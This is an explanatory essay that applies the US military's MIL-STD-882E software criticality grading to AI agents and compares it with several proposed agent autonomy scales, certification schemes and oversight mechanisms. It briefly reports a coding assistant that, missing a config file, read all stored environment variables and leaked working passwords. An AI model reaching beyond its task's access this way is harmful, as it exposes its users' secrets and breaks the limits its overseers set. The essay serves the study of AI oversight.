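# Autonomy-graded assurance as a template for overseeing AI systems

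## How US defence practice grades software by its authority over hazards

Under autonomy-graded assurance, the more authority a piece of software has, the more evidence is required before people may use it. The United States military grades the software in its weapons, vehicles and equipment this way. A program that prints a duty roster needs no safety testing, while one that can launch a missile with nobody able to stop it must be examined down to the code. Builders and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) must similarly decide how much proof to require before an AI system may act, and the defence scheme is one candidate template.

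The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for grading software in *System Safety* (2012), a standard engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers hazards in hardware and software from first design to disposal, and it binds a contractor when a contract cites it. The department's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), directs the lead systems engineer of a defence programme to use the standard's method.

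### Hazards, mishaps and severity

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A cracked fuel line in a truck is a hazard, and the fire it could cause is a mishap. The harm must be unintentional, so a shell going off during loading is a mishap, but a shell destroying its target is not. The one exception is environmental damage, which the Department of Defense counts even when it comes from a planned event.

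Severity grades how bad the mishap could be. Meeting any one of the criteria in a row is enough.

| Severity | Harm to people | Environmental impact | Monetary loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
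| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The loss of a $10 million aircraft with no one aboard therefore receives the same severity rating as a death. Catastrophic is also the highest category on the scale, so a mishap that kills one mechanic is rated the same as one that kills a thousand people.

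### Why the scheme grades effort

For hazards in general, the Department of Defense combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, on a scale from frequent to improbable (generally less than one in a million), to assign a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. It treats software differently because nobody has a trustworthy probability to use. A maker of hydraulic valves can count how many fail per thousand hours, since valves of one model wear out in similar ways. Software doesn't wear out, but a faulty line of code is there from the first day and does harm whenever the wrong input reaches it, which may be on the first sortie or never. Engineers can also infer little about one program from the record of another written for a different job. The department calls finding such a probability "difficult at best" and rules out historical data as a basis for it. It therefore grades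 the control that the software has and the harm that could follow, both of which engineers can judge from the design, and sets the amount of analysis and testing to match. Completing that work gives confidence in the software but does not yield a failure rate.

Smith (2012) described the procedure in four steps in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the then new standard. Engineers start from a hazard they have already identified and work out how much control the software has over it. They combine that control with the hazard's severity to find how much work the software needs, then check whether anyone did the work.

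### The five control categories

The second step assigns each software function a control category from 1 to 5, where a lower number means more authority. The category applies to that function in its particular system, so a single flight computer can have functions in several categories. The standard gives no examples; the ones below are illustrations.

1. Autonomous. The software controls hardware that could cause harm, and no planned safeguard or person can detect a fault and step in before the mishap. The flight computer of a fighter too unstable for a person to fly unaided is in this position: it moves the control surfaces many times a second, and the pilot could not react in time.
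2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls the hardware, but there is time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. An example is the software that runs the fuel pumps at an airbase, where a mechanical relief valve opens by itself if the pressure climbs too high.
3. Redundant fault tolerant. The software issues a command, but something or someone else must complete it, and several independent protections cover each hazardous condition. An artillery computer might aim the gun and call for the shot, while the gun cannot fire until a soldier closes the firing switch and separate interlocks confirm that the breech is shut and the barrel points in a permitted direction.
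4. Influential. The software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator has to act on it to avoid a mishap. A program that tracks engine wear in a fleet of trucks and suggests which to service first would usually belong here.
5. No safety impact. The software neither controls anything hazardous nor carries safety information. Payroll is the obvious case.

"Autonomous" here refers to whether an independent check on the software exists and has time to work, not to how intelligent the software is. A simple software timer wired to a detonator would be in category 1, while a very capable program that only drafts reports could be in category 5. The check need not be a person, since the Department of Defense refers to a "control entity", a term it leaves out of its list of definitions.

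Categories 2 and 3 include software that only displays information. If a cockpit warning requires the pilot to take a set action immediately, and a missing warning would let the mishap happen, the warning software is in category 2 even though it moves no hardware. The scale mainly grades authority, but the department also factors in some complexity. In its notes, it mentions interacting parallel processors and multiple interfaces for category 1, and moderately complex functions with few interfaces for category 2. When authority and complexity point to different categories, as with a simple function that nobody can interrupt or a complex one that somebody can, the main definition, which concerns detection and intervention, is the better guide.

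### From category to required work

The third step combines the control category with severity. The result is the criticality index, a number from 1 to 5 in which 1 demands the most work. This is the full table from the standard, with the category names added:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
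| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The software's authority affects the index more when the potential harm is catastrophic than when it is negligible. Across the first four categories of authority, the index runs from 1 to 3 for catastrophic harm but is always 4 for negligible harm. The Department of Defense warns against confusing this table with the similar one for hardware risk. An index of 1 only means that the software needs more analysis and testing, whereas a high hardware risk counts against a design.

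Each index has a level of rigor, which is the set of analysis and test tasks needed to give enough confidence that a function will perform as required.

| Criticality index | Minimum tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
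| 4 | Run safety-specific tests |
| 5 | Nothing further, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function has no bearing on safety |

Requirements state in writing what the software must do. Architecture is how the software is divided into parts, design is how each part works, and code is the text that programmers write. The analysis gets closer to the code with each step from index 4 to index 1, and it covers the code itself only at index 1.

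One line per level gives engineers little guidance. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, also finds that MIL-STD-882E has little detail on which mitigation strategies go with which level of risk. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the armed services' own software safety specialists, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, fills part of the gap for software. It sets out thirteen process tasks, beginning with a management plan before the contract and ending with checks on changes to the system in service. Engineers grade the software in the fourth task. They break the system into functions, record what would follow if each one failed, grade the severity, find where in the software each safety-significant function is implemented,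 and assign the index. They analyse the code in the ninth task.

The Department of Defense's appendix lists suggested checks such as code walkthroughs, reviews by people independent of the developers, tests with inputs outside the expected range, and tests that deliberately provoke failures. Engineers often judge the thoroughness of such tests by code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities let a programme adjust the detailed list if the buyer and the developer both approve. That flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers everything from trucks to missiles, but both parties have schedules to meet, which may give them a reason to approve fewer checks.

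### One function, three designs

Suppose a warship's engine room has a system that puts out fires by flooding the room with carbon dioxide. If it releases the gas while sailors are inside, they can suffocate, so the severity is catastrophic. In the first design, software reads the smoke sensors and opens the gas valve at once, and nobody can intervene. The function is in category 1 and its index is 1, so engineers must analyse everything down to the code.

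The designers then add a thirty-second siren and an abort switch on its own circuit. The function is now semi-autonomous, because an independent mechanism has time to intervene. The index is still 1. Time to intervene does not lower it on its own when someone could die, because categories 1 and 2 share that number in the catastrophic column.

In a third design, the software can request the gas but cannot open the valve itself. The valve opens only if a hard-wired circuit with its own heat sensors confirms the request. A separate interlock keeps the valve shut until a sailor outside has cleared and locked the room. Because one independent safeguard now completes the command and another backs it up, the function moves to category 3 and its index to 2. Code analysis is no longer required. The severity is unchanged because the gas is as deadly as before.

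Some of the saved effort goes into scrutinising the safeguards, because the Department of Defense counts an item as safety-critical if it serves to mitigate a catastrophic or critical hazard. Any software inside the safeguards also needs its own index. The safeguards create a second hazard too, which is that the gas will not be released in a real fire. Still, the department prefers the kind of safeguards used in the third design. It ranks removing the hazard first, followed by changes to the design, engineered safeguards, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on that last group alone.

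### When the work is not done

The scheme does not forbid a programme from going ahead if it runs out of money or time before finishing the tasks. Engineers record the missing work as a contribution to the system's risk, at a level the index fixes in advance, and the matter goes to the program manager, the official responsible for delivering the system. The manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. The Department of Defense's engineering instruction specifies who may accept it.

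| Index of the unfinished work | Risk recorded | Who may accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | The acquisition executive of the military department or agency, or the Defense Acquisition Executive |
| 2 | Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer |
| 3 | Medium | The program manager |
| 4 | Low | The program manager |

A program executive officer oversees a group of programmes; the Air Force changed the title to portfolio acquisition executive in July 2026. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also concur, and the Department of Defense requires this representative to be a peer of the official who accepts the risk. Acceptance must come before anyone faces the hazard. Under a separate rule, DoD Directive 3000.09, top Pentagon officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons.

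This arrangement makes skipped work visible and identifies who is responsible for it. It is weaker at the less critical levels, indices 3 and 4, where the official who decides whether to pay for the missing tests may also accept the risk of going without them. That official is also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule. Index 3 still includes influential software where the possible mishap is catastrophic.

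Some risk remains after the tasks are finished. Engineers use the results to reassess it, and the Department of Defense offers optional criteria that count barriers and again avoid probability. A software defect is a high risk if it can lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap, or if there is no independent interlock to prevent it. The risk is serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain and low if three do. In the engine room, a defect that wrongly calls for gas would be a high risk in the first design and a serious one in the second, where only the abort switch is left. It would be a medium risk in the third design, which has a circuit and an interlock, and keeping the abort switch as well would make it low. The count is reliable only if the barriers are independent, and two interlocks that share a power supply may amount to one.

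### The standing of the standard

MIL-STD-882E dates from May 2012 and remains in force with one amendment, Change 1 of 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says the amendment was meant to bring in the protection of civilians. It added a definition of civilian harm, included civilian protection among the requirements a programme may have to identify, and made small changes of wording. None of the changes Hales lists affects the control categories, the criticality table or the tasks.

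A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021, when the Pentagon chartered a joint working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with an industry one. Federal policy favours industry standards where they are practical. Hales recounts that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk table and did not require approval before people face a hazard. The Pentagon evidently considers the named official's signature essential.

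DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. Their presentation does not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI, although the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has a place in the group. They say the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in increments if the group recommends it and the Defense Standardization Council approves. No such edition appears to have come out by December 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the active and most current version. The joint services' software review panel is also still operating. In an August training session, *Developing a Software System for the Department of War*, whose title uses the department's newer name, Mutuel (2026) told developers what to expect from the panel.

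### Three kinds of AI system

The standard predates most of the AI now in use, but its definition of software is broad enough to include AI. The Department of Defense counts both instructions and data as software, and a trained AI model consists largely of data.

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. For example, to build an image classifier that picks out trucks in drone video, a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its labels match those that people gave to sample pictures, without anyone writing down what a truck looks like. The control categories apply easily to such a classifier because they depend on what a function controls and who can stop it. The level of rigor is harder to apply because it starts with analysis of written requirements and, at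 index 1, extends to analysis of code.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers or accounts. An agent restocking a motor pool might check the inventory, search suppliers' websites, fill in the order forms and pay. Military writers also use the term for software that flies an aircraft. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports flight tests of a modified fighter with an "AI agent" in control. (DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.) The fighter's software acts through the aircraft's controls, which engineers can list in advance, while the motor-pool agent can do whatever its accounts permit.

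A general-purpose model is built for many uses, and its role and hazards are settled only when someone deploys it. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example, and most AI agents consist of such a model with tools attached. *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a set of Pentagon slides on the department's generative AI service, gives the example of a user asking for every microcircuit bought in the past two years that failed a thermal shock test, together with better alternatives. If the answer goes into a briefing on suppliers, the model may have no safety impact. If an engineer uses the same answer to pick a part for a missile's safety circuit, the model has supplied safety information, and its control category depends on what other checks come between that answer and the finished missile.

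## Grading AI agents by autonomy level

Researchers and companies have begun to write their own authority scales for AI agents. Most of these scales grade how much a person takes part in the work, an idea much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents in-house, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and to SAE J3016, the car industry's levels of driving automation. ARC uses a scale based on five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

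### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical agent that has a web browser, a code runner and a document editor. At each level, the user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

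| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and runs the project | Full control; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share while the user works on the rest | Can edit the plan and the results, and take over a task at any time |
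| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for the user's expertise and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, stopping for passwords, obstacles and consequential actions | Can approve or reject, and can list in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report without any contact | Can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

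The line between levels 3 and 4 is the least obvious. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what it should contain, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks only for a yes or no. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits work with many small decisions. They suspect the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they see a use for it where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, such as in a sandboxed computing environment.

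### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company. The developer submits a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The certifier runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case. The agent's metadata includes the certificate, so other developers and agents can read it.

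Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment, and a change to any of them can void it. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval. If a change voids the certificate, the developer must repeat the procedure, though Feng and colleagues expect minor updates to pass faster. Developers change models and prompts often, so a certifier would need a firm rule for what counts as minor.

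The certificate describes how the agent works with its user, but does not establish whether its actions are safe. A level 3 certificate, for example, is a reason to expect the agent to consult someone. Feng and colleagues suggest using the certificate as one piece of evidence in a safety case, the wider argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They also suggest using the level to decide what to test more closely, such as long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and the parts that decide when to ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3.

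The proposed method for finding an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed decides its level. But an agent can fail alone either because it stops and waits for permission or because it is not good enough at the job. The pass mark does not distinguish between these causes, though the session logs might. An agent that fails because it lacks skill could therefore be given a low autonomy level even if it has no tendency to stop before it does damage.

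*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email, run commands and manage files, encounters the same difficulty with a different scale. It places its agents at only level 2 on Mirsky's six-level scale because they could not reliably recognise when a situation exceeded their competence and hand over to a person, which level 3 requires. An agent that is less likely to stop itself therefore receives a lower autonomy grade on this scale.

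### Authority that follows the evidence

A certificate can go out of date while the agent is working. If an owner has tested a trading agent only in calm markets, the results remain valid for those conditions but stop applying when the market crashes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority as it runs. The owner sets a ceiling on that authority. A control layer that the agent cannot alter then checks which evidence about the agent still applies to present conditions, and sets the agent's permissions below the ceiling accordingly.

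Shajari's example is a trading agent with five levels of autonomy. At A0 it only observes. At A1 it can analyse the market and propose orders but cannot place them, and at A2 it can place an order once a person has approved it. At A3 it trades by itself within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. Shajari does not present these levels as universal. Autonomy is one of eleven dimensions of authority in the scheme, which also include the permitted actions, the accounts, the size of orders and the date permission expires. The example rules require support for nine claims before the agent may place a live order, including claims about the model, the market data, the trading strategy, the risk controls and the link to the broker.

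In one test, Shajari left the agent unchanged but moved the simulated market into a state that the agent's evaluation had not covered. The agent's level fell from A3 to A1, its largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost the right to trade live. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, Shajari applied two owners' policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy cut the agent to A1 and a $1,000 order limit, while the tolerant one left it at A3, trading live with orders of up to $5,000. The level therefore depends on how much risk the owner decides to take as well as on the evidence. The defence criticality table leaves less room for such differences because it gives every programme the same index for the same grades unless officials formally approve a different table.

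Shajari tested one trading prototype with a simulated broker and fed the changes in directly. The results support the rules for responding to a known change, but they don't show that monitors would detect a real one in time.

Here the evidence comes first and determines the authority, whereas engineers in the defence scheme first grade the software's authority and then do the work that the grade requires. *Soei* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that write software. An agent earns a level for one class of tasks and loses it automatically if later test results or production data get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. An agent that only suggests code needs no evidence. One that merges and deploys code unattended needs, among other things, a signed record of where each piece of its output came from and a log that engineers can replay.

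### A pass mark that rises with autonomy

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) keeps the order used in defence and sets out four levels for agents in regulated businesses such as banks and insurers. At L0 an agent makes suggestions, and at L1 it draws up plans for a person to approve. At L2 it acts within set boundaries and refers a case to a person when its confidence drops below a threshold. At L3 it acts alone within its permitted area and reports afterwards.

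The higher the level, the more test scenarios the agent must face and the larger the share it must pass. If N is the number of scenarios and P the pass mark, then for any level j above level i:

N(j) > N(i) and P(j) > P(i)

Tuan and Sanyal call this an axiom of the framework, "not a theorem", and leave engineers to supply the numbers for each level.

To sketch a derivation, suppose a bank can tolerate one bad action in 200 reaching its customers, and its reviewers catch nine bad actions in ten. An agent that needs their approval may then err 5% of the time, while an agent acting alone may err only 0.5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below p needs about 3/p representative scenarios with no failures, which is about 60 for the supervised agent and 600 for the agent acting alone. The agent acting alone needs more tests and must meet a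 stricter standard, as the axiom requires, but only because of the assumption about the reviewers. If they catch nothing, both agents need the same testing. The axiom holds where each step up the scale removes a working check, which a scale of user involvement cannot guarantee.

An agent that passes receives a certificate containing its permitted area, the scenarios, the results, the verdict, the date and a digital signature. The signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, the model and the rulebook behind the tests, so changing any of them voids the certificate. In the implementation that Tuan and Sanyal describe, agents with a pass rate of at least 95% are approved, those from 80% to just under 95% go to an authorised person for review, and those below 80% are blocked from deployment.

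The pass rate counts all failures equally. An agent can fail 15 of 300 scenarios and still be approved, even if all 15 failures are missed matches against a sanctions list. Tuan and Sanyal saw a small example of this problem at a Vietnamese bank, where they ran a screening agent in shadow mode, meaning its results did not take effect. The agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

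The framework also requires the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations. In the pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal generated scenarios from a structured model of an industry's rules, which covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements. This was clearly better than the 33.1% covered by a common method based on invented user personas, but the difference from simple prompting was not statistically significant. Each test suite had only 30 scenarios, so larger suites might come closer to 95%.

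Under the axiom, more autonomy requires more of one kind of testing. In the defence scheme, the kind of work changes too, and at index 1 engineers must examine the code itself. Tuan and Sanyal do outline a similar progression of methods, from simulation to mathematical proof. An agent's autonomy is one factor in choosing the method, along with applicable regulations and the consequences of failure.

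### User involvement and hazard control

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe another scale, which they developed at ExxonMobil. It has five levels of permitted autonomy, from A1 ("hands on") to A5 ("mind off"). A separate five-level scale rates what the agent can do. With so many scales, the same level number can mean very different things.

| Scale | What level 3 means |
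| --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent plans and acts, consulting the user along the way |
| Shajari | The agent trades alone within set limits |
| Tuan and Sanyal | The agent acts entirely alone within its permitted area |
| Zheng and colleagues | The agent carries out a workflow under human supervision |
| Defence control categories | Someone or something else must complete the software's command, and several independent protections cover each hazard |

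The defence scale also numbers its levels in the opposite order, with 1 as the most authority. The larger difference is that most agent scales describe how involved the user is during the work, while the defence scale describes whether anything can stop a hazard after the software makes an error.

An agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale may not match its defence category. A level 2 agent works side by side with its user, who can take over at any time. But if it sends a wrong command to a chemical plant while the user is editing another document, the reaction may be under way before the user looks up, so in defence terms the function is autonomous. An agent that ran an airbase's fuel pumps all night with its user only observing would be at level 5, but a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself would still make it semi-autonomous, because the valve works even if nobody is awake.

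Feng and colleagues nearly make this point themselves. They conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so once a user gives a simple approval. A user's formal role also means little if the user misunderstands it. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents did not realise when they needed to take over.

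### Time, independence, reversibility and reach

A single autonomy number leaves out details such as how long a person has to intervene. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring the risk of agents in business, has a five-point scale of human oversight. At point 2, an action goes ahead after a delay unless a person intervenes, so the protection depends on the length of the delay. Thirty seconds is not enough if the supervisor is away. At point 3, a person reviews summaries of the agent's actions once a day, and can learn from a wrong payment but is too late to stop it.

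A check also has to work when the agent fails, but many agent scales rely on the agent to start the check. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a level 4 agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Tuan and Sanyal's L2 agent asks for help when its confidence drops. In both designs, the same misjudgement can cause a harmful action and keep the agent from asking for help. The defence standard calls for independent mechanisms for this reason. Separate software that blocks a list of forbidden actions comes much closer to that than telling the agent to be careful.

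*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system for dispatching vehicles and equipment at mines. The current prototype has this problem. It refers safety-critical and irreversible actions to a human dispatcher, but only the autonomy setting guarantees this. The design includes an independent layer of safety rules that the prototype does not yet have.

Reversibility is a third variable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates it from approval because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a code repository, which engineers can reverse, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, which they cannot. Some schemes build reversibility into their levels. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a system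 at the top level may carry out highly critical acts only within a bounded domain and under a reversibility requirement.

An agent's reach, or how much it can affect, also matters. Feng and colleagues call this agency and distinguish it from autonomy. Their example is an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator. Developers can limit reach without adding human supervision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested barriers around an agent, such as a sandbox, restricted network access and a spending cap. It cites OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, whose sandbox makes a fully automatic mode acceptable by limiting the damage the agent can do.

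The defence control category covers time and independence fairly well. It says little about reversibility and reach, which enter mainly through the severity grade.

### A coding agent, function by function

Suppose a city's ambulance dispatch service runs on software that a coding agent helps to maintain. The agent reads the service's logs for signs of trouble, proposes a fix, runs tests and deploys the new version to the live service. An engineer discusses each fix with the agent, then approves the release, which goes to every server at once. A lost emergency call could cost a life, so the severity is catastrophic. One reasonable way to grade the four functions is this:

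| Function | User's role | What could stop an error | Control category | Criticality index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the logs | Observer | The service's own alarms, which do not depend on the agent | 4 | 3 |
| Propose a fix | Consultant | The engineer's review, and tests that a separate release system runs | 3 | 2 |
| Run the tests | Observer | The release system repeats the tests, and the engineer has reviewed the code | 3 | 2 |
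| Deploy | Approver | Nothing, once deployment begins | 1 | 1 |

Reading the logs is more autonomous than deploying if we judge by the user's role, because nobody takes part in it. The control categories rank them the other way around. The engineer's approval does little to safeguard deployment because it comes before the agent installs anything. Even if the engineer approves the right version, the agent can install the wrong one, and calls will already be failing by the time anyone finds out.

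These grades depend on details that a general description of the agent would leave out. If the city switches off the old alarms because the agent reads the logs so well, a fault that the agent misses will go unnoticed until calls fail. Reading the logs then moves to category 2, and its index becomes 1, although the agent does the same work as before. If the release system relies on the agent's report that the tests passed, the engineer's review is the only check left. Neither the fix nor the tests would then have the several independent protections that category 3 requires.

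The team could also make deployment safer by adding a separate monitor that detects failing calls and restores the old version within seconds, while the telephone system keeps callers on the line. Deployment would then be in category 2, still with an index of 1. Alternatively, the team could limit the agent to requesting a release. The release system would complete it after its own checks, and the old version would keep running, ready to take over automatically. That would justify category 3 and an index of 2. The engineer remains an approver throughout these changes. If the city then removed the approval step, the agent would rise to level 5 on the user scale, but its control category would stay at 3 as long as the other protections held.

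Even this grading does not account for the fact that a reversible action may have an irreversible result. Engineers can reinstall yesterday's software in a minute, but they cannot bring back the calls lost in that minute. The grading also does not distinguish between an agent whose credentials open one district's servers and one whose credentials open the whole city's, and the severity is catastrophic in both cases.

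### Whether a single level is enough

The best argument for a single level is that people will use it. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers, risk managers and other non-specialists help review AI systems, and that such a group will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. They found five levels workable at ExxonMobil. A single number is also easy to write into a contract, and another company's agent can read it.

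Their scheme assigns the number after a review of impact, reversibility and accountability. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could technically work at A4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other systems that use the data. Another agent advises engineers on oil and gas wells. It is capable of A3, but the company permits only A2, advice without action, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. The defence scheme also reduces authority to a single digit.

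However, it does so for each function, which a single level for a whole agent cannot do. With a single level, the ambulance service would have to test log reading as thoroughly as deployment, or deploy with no more evidence than log reading needs. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends certifying agents task by task for a similar reason, so that permission to compare products does not become permission to pay for them. A single level based on the user's role also rewards the wrong changes. Adding a button marked "approve" lowers the agent's level and may let the team skip some testing, but building an independent rollback system or narrowing the agent's credentials does not.

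Functions that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination, so someone has to assess the whole agent as well as grade each function separately. Zheng and colleagues rate each component of their data-repair system at the third level of capability but the whole system at the fourth, because together the components can diagnose a problem and act on it.

A grading scheme can be finer and still simple if it has few levels. Operators of the mining system choose among only three settings (suggest, act on approval, act automatically), few enough for a dispatcher to remember, but they choose separately for each agent and each class of situation. The automatic setting covers only reversible actions that someone has authorised in advance.

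## Combining an agent's authority with the severity of harm

The criticality table also uses severity, which the defence scale measures in deaths, injuries, environmental damage and money. That scale works for the ambulance service, but many of the harms that AI agents cause involve no injury or physical damage.

### Harms the scale leaves out

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant, unable to find a configuration file during a routine code review, instead read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked working passwords. A leaked password injures nobody, so engineers would have to grade the leak's severity by its financial cost. The Department of Defense counts the costs of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, of environmental clean-up and liabilities, and of injury and illness, plus any known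 fines. A fine for breaking data protection law would count, but the distress of someone whose medical records were made public would not, unless it made them ill.

Wrongful refusals are even harder to grade, because the grade depends on how far along the chain of consequences the engineers look. Suppose an agent rejects a valid claim for a disability benefit of $900 a month. The claimant's lost income isn't on the department's list, and a year of it would be graded negligible anyway. But if the claimant can no longer afford insulin and dies, the same error is catastrophic.

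The list also omits money stolen through fraud. Criminals used a cloned video image of an executive to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, as *AI is too risky to insure* (2025) recounts. If stolen money were on the list, Arup's loss would count as catastrophic, while a pensioner's loss of $90,000 in life savings would count as negligible.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a new severity scale, written to assess Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The scale drops the money thresholds and adds manipulation, discrimination and "consequential error", which covers false beliefs and bad judgements that make people's lives worse. Such an error is critical if it affects many people and one grade lower if it affects a few. The scale covers wrongful refusals in two places. Denying someone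 an important service is both a "direct harm", which is catastrophic, and a consequential error, so two careful assessors could grade the same refusal two steps apart.

AI models can also grade hazards. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that act in physical surroundings, used two language models to score each hazard from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores and divided them into four grades, with the top grade starting at 8.5. The models put the hazards in nearly the same order, and people who compared 30 pairs agreed with the order 93.3% of the time. This is fair evidence about which hazards are worse, but it doesn't support starting the top grade at 8.5 rather than 8. That choice matters because the boundaries in a criticality table determine how much work engineers do.

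### One session in a million

The defence scale grades one mishap at a time, but an AI agent can make the same small error in millions of separate sessions. Suppose a customer service agent makes a certain mistake in one session per million and handles ten million sessions a day:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 mistakes a day

That is 3,650 mistakes a year. If each costs $3,000, a single mistake is negligible, but a year of them costs almost $11 million, above the catastrophic threshold. For software in category 1, the index is 4 if engineers grade a single mistake and 1 if they grade the year's total.

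On the department's probability scale for hardware, "improbable" generally means below one in a million, but the rating depends on what engineers choose to count, such as flight hours, missile firings or the life of one item. The agent's mistake is on the edge of improbable when counted per session, even though it happens every two or three hours across the whole service. The software table omits probability, so the number of sessions doesn't affect the index.

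Ordinary testing would probably miss this fault. If each session independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 sessions has a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a day of service will almost certainly produce it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a way to narrow this gap. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if it has not done so yet. It then fits a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extends it to a larger number of queries. When the paper used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, so forecasting for ten million sessions would take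 a test of at least 10,000 queries. It also assumes that users will ask the same sorts of things as the testers.

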